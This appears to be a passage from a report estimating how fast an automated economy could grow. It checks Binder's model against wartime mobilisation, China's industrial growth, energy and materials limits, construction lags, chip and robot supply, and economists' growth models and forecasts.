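The best-known case of rapid conversion is American industry in the Second World War. The country made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year. By the end of the war, one assembly line was producing a B-24 bomber in less than an hour, according to EconTalk's *How Did America Build the Arsenal of Democracy?* (2025).

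The whole economy grew much more slowly. Real GDP rose by about three-quarters over the same four years, fast enough to double in roughly five, and electricity generation rose by about half. Similarly, in Binder's model, favoured industries multiply within a year or two, while energy takes several years. By December 1941 the government was rationing machine tools and almost nothing else. Machine tools are also among the goods that would be scarce in a robot boom.

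Carmakers' shift to military production in the Second World War illustrates what conversion involves. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) reports that none of them made military equipment before 1939. Converted plants could make most of the trucks and jeeps, but munitions needed new factories, and tanks and aircraft needed both converted plants and new factories. Raw materials ran short throughout the war, and design changes repeatedly disrupted production. Binder's model includes shortages but leaves out redesign, because every industry in it keeps using its existing methods. The first robot factories, however, would surely have to change their designs often.

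Switching products also lowers output for a while. Rockoff's *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of US Mobilization* describes Field's finding that total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, fell during the war, partly because plants lost production during changeovers. The Roosevelt Institute (2020) attributes the mobilisation to an unprecedented rise in employment and productivity. The two accounts may be compatible, since output per worker can rise while total factor productivity falls if each worker has more machinery. But if Field is right, car plants are unlikely to convert smoothly to making robots.

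Civilian spending hardly fell during World War II, according to the Roosevelt Institute, and civilian living standards rose. That makes Binder's assumption of constant consumption look reasonable, even for a country converting quickly. But part of the early increase in output came from workers and plants left idle by the Depression. *From Plowshares to Swords* finds that these mattered in the build-up before the United States entered the war and were relatively unimportant afterwards. An economy with little slack would start more slowly, unless robots or longer running hours made up the difference.

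The comparison with the Second World War fails mainly because war production doesn't compound. Bombers can't help make more bombers the way lathes can help make more lathes. Much of the effort of 1944 went into goods that were useless for further growth, while in a robot economy the same effort would have built factories. Jaworski and Yang (2025) also estimate that even the war's largest likely effect on national welfare in the following decades was modest. The war is evidence that a government can redirect a large economy within about three years, but not of how fast a self-copying economy would grow after that.

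### China's industrial build-up

China is a better guide to compounding growth because it reinvested around 40 percent of its GDP for much of the 2000s, in things such as factories, power stations and roads. Its steel output rose from about 130 million tonnes in 2000 to about 640 million in 2010, doubling roughly every four years. Electricity generation about tripled over the same period, doubling roughly every six years.

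In Binder's model, an economy that invests 30 percent and runs its plants around the clock doubles its energy output in 3.8 years. China took one and a half times as long while investing more, though much of its investment went into housing and cities, and it needed people to run every new plant. China's fast construction wasn't enough to match the model's pace. Tesla later built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites as current best practice.

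China also had outside help, which the world as a whole couldn't get. It bought advanced machinery abroad, copied methods other countries had already developed, and sold much of what it made to foreign customers. A single country that automated first could do the same, but if every large economy tried to convert at once, they would all bid for the same German and Japanese machine tools.

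## Adding the limits of energy, materials, construction and chips

Other inputs besides machine tools could also run short. Binder's maximum growth rate of 0.79 a year, for plants that run around the clock at his central costs, assumes that ore and oil stay as easy to extract as they are now. It also assumes that a power station starts working as soon as its parts are made. Neither would be true of an economy that doubles every year. When a mine has to dig through more rock for each tonne of metal, a dollar of output takes more capital, and the economy takes longer to copy itself. Construction delays also slow growth, because steel on a building site produces nothing until the building opens.

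### Energy without fossil fuels

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* examines how fast the economy could grow without fossil fuels, which now supply most of its energy. It replaces all power generation with one technology at a time, using an American government laboratory's cost projections for 2030. It also assumes that everything that burns fuel switches to electricity. Electric motors waste much less energy than engines, so one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, and electricity demand rises by only about 42 percent.

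| Energy source | Maximum growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's extraction costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| Wind | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Fossil fuels, if oil and gas need five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Solar with batteries lowers the growth rate by 43 percent, and about two-thirds of that loss comes from the batteries. Solar without batteries appears to lower the rate much less, but factories would have to stop at night and would lose the benefit of running around the clock. The rate with four hours of storage is 0.45, which is probably too high for an economy that relies on the sun alone, because a reader of the post pointed out, and Binder accepted, that four hours is too little. A real grid would mix several sources.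 Cheaper batteries would also help a little, and at the costs projected for 2035, the rate with batteries is 0.49.

Nuclear power needs no batteries, but the 0.50 leaves out construction time, which is long for reactors.

### How soon oil runs out

Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, but oil is gone once burned, and building things takes a lot of it. By the end of 2024 the world had extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remained. Binder estimates that about 500 billion barrels, or roughly a third of the oil used so far, went into making the buildings and machines that exist today. Building as much again would take another 500 billion, or 700 to 1,000 billion including transport and other uses during the build-out.

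At that rate, the remaining oil would run out when the capital stock was about 2.5 to 3 times its present size. Binder gives a higher limit in his main text, where he writes that oil would be largely exhausted by the time the economy had grown fourfold, and a lower one in his appendix, where he writes that oil can't support much more than a doubling. The one-third share is a rough guess based on how much of GDP goes into investment, so none of these figures is precise, but they all fall within the first two doublings.

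Natural gas and coal would last longer than oil. People have used only about 16 percent of the world's recoverable natural gas, and supplies would not run short until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal could support much more growth than that, though burning so much would be catastrophic for the climate. Some companies already make oil from coal and gas. Running out of cheap oil would therefore make growth slower and dirtier, but would not end it.

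Even if oil and gas took five times as much capital to extract, fossil fuels would still allow faster growth than nuclear power or solar with batteries. Maximizing growth would therefore mean continuing to burn them. Governments would presumably forbid that in a scenario where regulation works, so the scenario should use the lower growth rates that nuclear or solar would allow.

### Energy payback

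Energy limits growth more tightly than other industries do because power plants take so much energy to build. A power system's payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If that is two years, the system can't grow faster than 0.5 a year, even if nothing else limits it.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4*, Binder calculates payback times for whole industries, including everything their suppliers use. Solar power with current technology has a payback time of about 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. Steelmaking and machine tools each take less than a month. The maximum rate for the whole solar economy is 0.48, compared with 1.15 for fossil fuels. Both figures are for an economy without offices and other things that only human workers need, which is why the fossil rate is higher than 0.79. If energy cost nothing, the rate would rise only from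 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would limit growth.

Solar power could in principle improve a great deal. Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years, but they wouldn't need to last that long if the economy doubled every few months. Binder sketches a system of thin panels that last one year. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Even when he includes the factories that build the system, energy supply would allow the economy to double in weeks.

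The design depends on perovskite tandem solar cells, which nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder allows for decades of engineering progress. The design therefore doesn't belong in the first years of a scenario with human-level AI. A cheaper panel that lasts five years is much more plausible and would help for the same reason.

### Electricity in 2026

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA projects that they will use about 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, around 3 percent of world demand. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks* reports that data centres' use rose 17 percent that year, while the world's total rose 3 percent. Use by AI-focused data centres rose 50 percent, according to Jones (2026) in *AI and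 data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth* (2026) reports that Google's consumption grew by more than 140 percent between 2021 and 2025, doubling in a little over three years.

That is about as fast as energy output has to double at the start of the industrial boom. But Google could take a bigger share of a slowly growing supply. In the boom, the whole supply has to double in two and a half to four years, growing 19 to 33 percent a year.

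The difficulty of connecting to the grid, rather than a lack of money, holds back the supply of electricity to data centres. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) points out that five technology companies now invest more, mostly in data centres, than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. In 2025 the IEA reported that new transmission lines took four to eight years to build in advanced economies, that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years, and that buyers of gas turbines faced waits of several years. It estimated that about a fifth of planned data-centre projects could be late.

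The shortages had not eased by 2026. Orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70 percent in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Data Centre Magazine's *IEA Warns Grids Must Scale for Data Centre Surge* reports a queue of more than 2,500 gigawatts for grid connections. In the Netherlands, a large new customer can wait ten years for a connection. Dublin's grid operator has stopped signing agreements with data centres until 2028, according to Latitude Media's *Global grid congestion puts 20% of data center projects at risk*.

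Solar power is growing fast. In 2025, for the first time, it added more to the world's energy supply than any other source, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026).

### Falling ore grades

An ore's grade is the share of it that is metal. Miners usually dig the richest ore first, so the grade falls as they extract more. Halving the grade means digging and crushing twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, which takes roughly twice the energy and equipment. The energy and equipment needed to smelt each tonne hardly change, because the smelter still receives concentrate of the same quality.

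Copper is the most serious constraint among the metals that industry uses in bulk. The average grade of mined copper ore fell from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent today. People have mined about 800 million tonnes so far, and doubling the world's capital stock would take about 800 million more. Binder estimates that the grade would then be about 0.37 percent, and that mining a tonne of copper would need 1.4 times as much capital as it does today. The estimated multiple rises to 2 for an economy five times the present size and 3.3 for one ten times the size.

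The estimate stops being useful past that point. Below a grade of about 0.1 percent, copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can sort from the rock. Its atoms sit inside ordinary minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers would switch to aluminium long before ore grades fell that low. Aluminium is extremely abundant and is already used in most overhead power lines, although an aluminium motor is about 1.3 times as large as a copper one of the same power.

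Even large increases in mining costs change the growth rate very little, because mining is only about 4 percent of the supply chain for new capital. The table shows how the maximum growth rate changes from 0.79 if one kind of mining needs more capital.

| Kind of mining | Twice the capital | 5 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
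| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| All mining, including coal and stone | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Binder expects the capital needed for copper, nickel, lead and zinc to rise two- to threefold over the first several doublings, and the capital needed for iron to rise by about half. Together these increases lower the growth rate by about 0.02. Iron matters most because the boom uses so much steel. Iron is also plentiful, and the poorest ore mined is still about half as rich as the best.

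Some metals are scarce in a different way. Dysprosium, which keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, occurs mixed with other rare earths in fixed proportions. Getting enough could mean processing 50 to 100 times its weight in unwanted rare earths. A rich economy could afford that, but most dysprosium comes from southern China and Myanmar, so a country on bad terms with China might not get any for several years at any price.

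### Why waiting costs more when growth is fast

A factory that opens today was built from materials produced months ago, when the economy was smaller. If the economy grows slowly, the difference hardly matters. If it doubles every year, it was 71 percent of its present size six months ago, so proportionally fewer factories open today than if construction took no time.

Binder gives a simple formula for this in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*. If *a* is the growth rate without any delay and *L* is the construction lag in years, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

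*g* = *a* e^(−*gL*)

The last factor is the size of the economy when builders committed the materials, compared with its size now. With a lag of six months, the formula gives these rates:

| Growth rate without a lag | With a six-month lag | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.095 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 0.59 | 26% |
| 2.00 | 1.13 | 43% |

When the lag is longer than the doubling time, better factories raise growth only modestly. With a two-year lag, doubling *a* from 2 to 4 raises actual growth from 0.60 to 0.80.

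The full model has separate lags for structures and for equipment, and the effect on the maximum rate is similar.

| Equipment lag | No lag for structures | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The lag is only about half the building time, because builders commit resources throughout construction. If a factory takes a year to build, its foundations may be laid twelve months before they become useful, but the last machine is installed shortly before production starts.

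Tesla's Shanghai factory, built in 168 days, therefore corresponds to a lag of about three months. Denain and Rivière (2026) report in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, that the factory produced its first trial cars eight months after work began. They think six to nine months is achievable in China if money is not a constraint, though ten to twelve is usual there. Similar projects in most Western countries take two years or more, which means a lag of at least one year. In the table, moving from Shanghai's speed to the Western speed lowers the growth rate from 0.70 to 0.59, at which the economy could still double in 1.2 years.

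Converting an old plant is the best shortcut for Western countries. Denain and Rivière estimate that a conversion takes six to ten months, and Ford took eight to ten months to convert a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

### Lags during the conversion

Delays slow growth more at the start of the boom than later. In Binder's sector-by-sector model of the conversion, energy output doubles in 2.4 years if new capital works immediately, and in 4.1 years if there is a half-year lag in every sector.

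| Share of GDP invested | Energy doubles, no lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

A six-month lag adds 1.7 years because the delays follow one another. Machine makers have to install new machine tools before they can equip more steel mills, and the mills have to be running before anyone can build more power stations. Binder thinks an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic, so he estimates that the first doubling would take about four years. That would require construction at close to Chinese speeds from the beginning, when the building crews are still mostly human. An economy with ordinary Western building times would need closer to six years.

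### Building time, permits and queues

Published waiting times combine the time needed to make something, the time needed to get permission, and the time spent in a queue behind other customers. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers wait years for one because there are too few factories. More factories would shorten that wait, but little can be done to make concrete harden faster.

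In *Part 3*, Binder gives every industry its own lag, based only on physical building and manufacturing times. He assumes that AI eliminates permitting time and that robot crews match the fastest construction on record. The maximum growth rate is then 0.68, close to the simpler version's.

An estimate of what is physically possible can leave out permits, but a scenario in which regulation works has to include them. Reviews needn't slow growth much, because developers can apply early and don't have to buy materials while they wait. But regulators would have a lot of applications to review. If permits take two years and the economy doubles every year, regulators have to approve factories today for an economy four times as large. They would need AI to do much of the reviewing, or standard designs that they could approve once and allow anywhere.

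The maximum rate also rightly excludes queues for equipment such as transformers, because transformer factories would multiply along with everything else. Queues do matter during the conversion, because manufacturers won't build another plant unless they believe demand will last. A company that has been through earlier booms may prefer a long order book to an expansion it could regret.

### Chips

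Computing seems cheap in this scenario if Binder's central estimate is right. One server with eight AI chips can control about 30 robots, so the 20 million robots he expects around the fourth year would need about 670,000 servers. The servers, including their buildings and power supply, would cost about $280 billion. According to the IEA, five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned to invest three-quarters more in 2026. The robots and servers together would use about half as much electricity as the world's data centres did in 2025.

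If matching a human brain takes a hundred times as much computing, which is within the range of published estimates, the servers would cost $28 trillion. That is close to the yearly output of the United States, and the world's chip factories couldn't supply them in four years.

Chip supply was already tight in 2026. Eco-Business lists high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, among the bottlenecks for data centres. New plants would add supply only slowly, because an advanced chip spends about 90 days in production and a new plant needs a long period of adjustment before most of its chips work. Binder expects AI to make production about three times as fast, but he assumes it can only shorten the adjustment period, not eliminate it.

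The commenter who expected chips to hold back the boom also thought they would soon limit AI itself more than money or electricity would. In *Part 4*, Binder takes this risk more seriously than he did in his reply. He writes that chips, robots and vehicles have much longer supply chains than steel or power, and could plausibly hold growth back more than energy does.

His reply that chips are a small part of total capital isn't enough, because a small part can still limit growth. If each robot needs a chip and chip output doubles every two years, the number of working robots also doubles every two years, even if the chip is 1 percent of the cost. Growth can exceed that only if each chip does more work. Yearly gains in AI efficiency would make this possible, and recent gains have been very large. But if governments enforce a capability ceiling by restricting AI research, they may also slow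 the research that lets one server run more robots.

### Robots

In Binder's model, the number of robots grows from near zero to 20 million in about four years. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts the number above 20,000, of which only about a tenth went to real-world work. The rest were mostly for research, data collection and entertainment. Production is growing fast, but from a tiny base, and this growth is weak evidence of demand for robots that do useful work.

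The reducer is the part most likely to run short. It is a precision gearbox between a motor and a joint that turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 of them. If all the world's suitable reducers went into humanoids, factories could make about 500,000 robots a year. Cameras, batteries and bearings are so plentiful that demand from robot makers would hardly affect the market.

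Denain and Rivière imagine that useful robots arrive at the end of 2027 and cause a huge jump in demand. Reducer output could then grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for the 5 to 15 million humanoids a year that Binder compared with his own results. But that range is based only on reducer supply. When they also allow for the time it takes to build factories, Denain and Rivière call 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think anything above 15 million would take unusual luck.

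These are yearly production rates, whereas Binder counts all the robots in use. If output keeps doubling each year, a rate of 1.5 to 3 million in the third year leads to roughly 4 to 9 million robots by the end of the fourth, and a rate of 5 to 10 million leads to 14 to 29 million. Binder's 20 million is therefore only within reach in the more ambitious case. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories and leave out robots that build robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves.

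Factory space is less of a problem than it may seem. By one estimate, making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet, or some 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and about 40,000 construction workers to build them.

Costs are less encouraging. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the parts for one humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000, so Binder's $30,000 for a finished body assumes large savings from mass production. McKinsey also reports that suppliers won't build dedicated production lines until demand rises, while demand stays low because robots are expensive without those lines. Useful robots would probably break this deadlock quickly, since buyers who could earn back the price in weeks or months would pay suppliers to expand.

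Magnets could be harder to supply. Robot motors rely on rare-earth magnets, and Alden notes in *The robot boom has a magnet problem* that even forecasters who expect a boom name magnets and rare-earth refining as a possible bottleneck. S&P Global (2026) reports similar warnings from industry analysts. Motors can use ordinary ferrite magnets instead, but these store only about a tenth as much energy, so the robots would be heavier and weaker.

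Tesla's experience is a reason for caution about the first years. In July 2026 the company was still installing its first dedicated production lines for Optimus, its humanoid robot, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Elon Musk told analysts that Optimus would be Tesla's hardest product yet to scale up.

### All the limits together

Binder adds the limits one after another. The last row uses the Ramsey savings rule, under which people consume part of the extra output.

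| Limits included | Plants run as now | Around the clock, with maintenance | All 168 hours a week | Growth over a year, around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 134% |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 120% |
| Twice the capital for mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 101% |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 80% |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 38% |

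Consumption affects growth more than all the physical limits combined. The table uses lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures, which correspond to factories that take about a year to build. That assumption is reasonable and doesn't depend on matching Shanghai's construction speed.

The calculation allows too little for energy. It doubles the capital for mining and fuel to cover the switch away from fossil fuels, which lowers the rate only to 0.70, whereas solar with batteries lowers it to 0.45. Starting from 0.45, the same lags reduce the rate to roughly 0.40, and consumption reduces it to about 0.20. Output would then grow by 22 percent a year and double every three and a half years, which is faster than any large economy has sustained but below the threshold for explosive growth. A scenario that runs on solar power and lets people consume much of the new wealth therefore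 needs better batteries, cheaper panels or more efficient factories to reach 30 percent.

Most of these limits delay growth without stopping it. Poorer ore and slow construction make each doubling take longer, and queues for transformers and turbines last only until someone builds more factories for them. Gas, coal, nuclear power and sunlight can all replace oil, which could otherwise stop the boom. A lasting shortage of chips or magnets is a more serious risk, because it could hold back everything else. Governments could also stop the boom by refusing permission to build.

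Land limits how much solar power an economy can generate, however much it invests. Binder calculates that covering all the world's land with solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, about 330 times the roughly 18 terawatts the world uses now. If energy use doubled each time the economy doubled, the economy would reach that limit after a little more than eight doublings.

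## Checking the result against growth models and expert forecasts

Binder's automated economy grows by 38 percent a year, even with every physical limit included and people consuming part of the gains. In a survey published in March 2026, economists expected about a tenth of that rate, even if AI and robots outperform people at most work by 2030. Different assumptions could explain the gap. Binder assumes that machines do everything, while many economists expect people to keep doing some work for a long time and expect this to slow growth in the rest of the economy.

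### The weak-link argument

Building a house takes drawings, bricks and bricklayers. If AI makes the drawings free, the house gets a little cheaper, but the bricklayers still take just as long to build it. Economists apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. When some tasks become cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on the tasks that remain expensive, and those tasks increasingly determine how fast output can grow. This is called the Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

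Its strength depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. When a task's relative price falls by 1 percent, people use roughly σ percent more of it relative to other tasks. If σ is 0.5 and the price falls to a quarter of what it was, people use only twice as much of the task, so they spend half as much on it.

The usual formula for output, with everything measured as a multiple of today's level, is

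*Y* = [Σ *w* *x*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *x* is the amount of each task that the economy performs, *w* is that task's share of today's costs, and Σ means adding up over all tasks. With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to

1/*Y* = Σ *w*/*x*

If AI makes half of all tasks free, the economy can do unlimited amounts of them, so their *x* becomes infinite and their terms disappear from the sum. The other half contributes 0.5, so 1/*Y* is 0.5 and output only doubles. If AI makes 90 percent of tasks free, the remaining tenth contributes 0.1 and output rises tenfold.

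Those results assume displaced workers do no other work. If they all move to the tasks that still need people, output rises fourfold in the first example and a hundredfold in the second.

| Share of tasks made free | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.5, displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |
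| 99% | 4.6 times | 100 times | 1 million times | 10,000 times |

The answer depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* uses 0.5, which goes back to one estimate across three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

The formula also limits how large the economy can get, but not how fast it gets there. A tenfold rise over ten years is 26 percent a year, which is close to explosive growth, while the same rise over thirty years is 8 percent a year.

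Weak links could also let industrial output grow explosively while GDP does not. Suppose half of today's spending goes to goods that robots can make and half to services that only people can provide. If robot output doubles every year, the services stay the same and σ is 0.5, total output grows by 33 percent in the first year, 20 in the second and 11 in the third. By the fifth year growth falls to 3 percent, although the factories make 32 times as much as at the start. So an economist who forecasts modest GDP growth could still find Binder's factories plausible. But the example only holds if robots never learn to provide the services and nobody accepts goods in place of them.

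### When machines can do everything

Binder's main calculation has stronger weak-link effects than any of these examples, because no industry in it can substitute one input for another. The economy still grows quickly because it can make more of every input. A task holds back growth permanently only if the economy can't do more of it, and under full automation no task depends on a fixed number of people.

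Restrepo (2025) turns this reply into a theory in *We Won't be Missed*. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the economy does more of that work or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science and national security. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays reasonable. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

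Restrepo assumes that computers can do any job with some finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Suppose people kept one bottleneck job, such as running the power grid, while AI did ever more of everything else. As the economy grew, an hour of grid work would become more and more valuable, because more output would depend on it. Eventually it would be worth handing the job to computers, however inefficiently they did it. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck job, so machines end up doing all of them. People may keep some supplementary work, because their wages there are too low for automation to be worth the computing.

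Output then approaches

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*) + *N*

*Q* is the supply of computing, and *A* is output per unit of computing. *H* is the computing needed to replace the people who work alongside the machines, and *N* is what people contribute through supplementary work. *H* and *N* have upper limits but *Q* doesn't, so in the long run output grows as fast as computing. Workers still earn wages, but never more than the cost of the computing that would replace them, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

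For physical work, Restrepo treats *Q* as a bundle of energy and computing that can also run machines. He takes its growth rate as given, so his theory doesn't predict how fast an automated economy would grow. Binder's calculation could supply that rate.

The theory also describes a distant limit. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations a second and that one human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18. By those estimates, the world's computers would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The figure for computers comes from a 2023 source, and computing has grown quickly since. But even at 3.3-fold growth a year, computers would take about nine to thirteen years from that starting point to match the brains of everyone alive.

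Restrepo's result depends on governments letting machines do all bottleneck work, including some of the government's own. A law requiring people to check a fixed share of the machines' work would create a weak link that more computing power could not remove. Judicial work, which Restrepo suggests is supplementary, may also be a bottleneck if every new factory needs a permit and every disputed permit needs a human judge.

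### Epoch AI's model

*GATE* simulates how spending on AI leads to economic growth and how the higher output then pays for more AI chips. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, AI chips, AI research and ordinary capital. The computing used to train AI determines what share of tasks it can do, and the computing used to run it determines how much of that work gets done.

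Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, but that explosive growth requires AI to do about 50 to 70 percent of them. The default setting for weak links is equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.6, and they were surprised by how little this slowed growth.

They then added three assumptions that slow growth. Developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less. Investors think there is an even chance that AI will never get beyond 30 percent of tasks. Displaced workers can't move to other work. With all three, world output still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and growth becomes explosive near full automation.

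The weak-link formula helps explain the 12 percent. At an elasticity of 0.6, making 40 percent of tasks free raises output about 2.2-fold if the displaced workers do nothing else. That is growth of 12 percent a year if the gain arrives over about seven years, but less than 3 percent a year if companies take thirty years to adopt the technology. *GATE* counts a task as automated once AI can do it, and Potlogea and Ho concede that the model leaves out the slow spread of technology through the economy.

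Some of the results are hard to believe. In the default run, growth is 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and about 60 times what five large technology companies invested that year. Potlogea and Ho can't say which missing factor explains the difference. They suggest that the world may be investing too little, but a model whose investment figure is so far from the actual one could be equally wrong about growth.

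### RAND's tool and agent worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In Agent World, it can replace workers and researchers entirely, and its owners can copy it. New ideas raise productivity in both worlds, but the number of researchers depends on the human population in Tool World, while in Agent World AI researchers can be added as fast as computing.

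Sytsma ran the model many times with different assumptions. On average, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and its economy was three to four times as large by 2045. A few extreme runs raise those averages greatly. The median gap was 2.6 points a year, which over twenty years would make Agent World's economy only about 1.7 times as large. In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World grew faster because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

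The largest gains came when AI replaced nearly all researchers. Where agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, growth was 25 points or more above Tool World's by 2045. Partial replacement added much less, as expected if human researchers limit the pace of research. The most important inputs were how many agents a unit of computing could support and how much the economy invested in computing. The difference in investment may explain much of the gap with *GATE*, where the planner invests heavily from the first year.

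### Korinek and Jones's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, the growth economist Charles Jones and three co-authors, covers only the period to 2030. They estimate that AI performed about 1.4 percent of the work in the economy in mid-2026. In their extreme scenario, that share reaches 30 percent by 2030, or about half of all cognitive work. In this scenario, AI also more than doubles productivity wherever people use it, replaces the worker in nine cases out of ten, and creates no new tasks for people.

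In the fastest scenario, GDP growth reaches 15.4 percent a year, compared with 5.4 percent in the middle scenario and 2.4 percent in the modest one. Wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in all other jobs, including those of electricians and builders, end up 34 percent higher because that work has become scarce compared with what AI can do.

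The result also depends on how readily investors supply more capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI, but if capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, the gain falls to 21 percent. Faster research contributes very little by 2030, partly because the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

Growth of 15 percent is more striking in this model than it would be in *GATE*, because it comes without rapid progress in robotics. But the boom couldn't last without robots. Once AI had taken over cognitive jobs, which make up 62 percent of employment, there would be no tasks left for it to automate.

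| Model | Robots | Regulation | Alignment | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | No separate treatment; manual and office tasks alike | Not modelled | Not modelled | 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, with all brakes; over 30% near full automation |
| Sytsma, Agent World | AI can do the work of robots as well as researchers | No major constraints | Solved, even for superintelligence | 4–6% a year on average to 2045 |
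| *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, extreme | No rapid progress | Politics left out | Catastrophic risks left out | 15.4% a year by 2030 |

None of these models combines capable robots, a ceiling on AI and rules that don't restrict factories. Growth is fast in *GATE* and Agent World mainly because owners can add machines much faster than the human workforce can grow. Binder relies on the same idea, so the models' agreement with him is weak evidence that he is right.

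### What the forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed five groups about AI and the American economy between October 2025 and February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 forecasters with a record of unusual accuracy ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public. The institute paid participants, who spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

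Respondents gave forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and it outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world. An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenario describes what AI can do, and respondents were warned that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay its use.

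The rapid scenario is therefore close to human-level AI with working robots, and in research it goes well beyond that. The economists gave it a 14 percent chance on average. These are the median growth forecasts, with the two groups of AI professionals combined:

| Group | All things considered, 2045–49 | Rapid scenario, 2025–29 | Rapid scenario, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
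| AI professionals | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues summarise the experts' forecast under rapid progress as growth of around 4 percent a year. The later period is the better test, because the scenario's abilities might not arrive until 2030. Even two decades after that, the median economist expects growth similar to that of the boom after the Second World War. By 2050 the American economy would be only 25 percent larger than in the economists' ordinary forecast.

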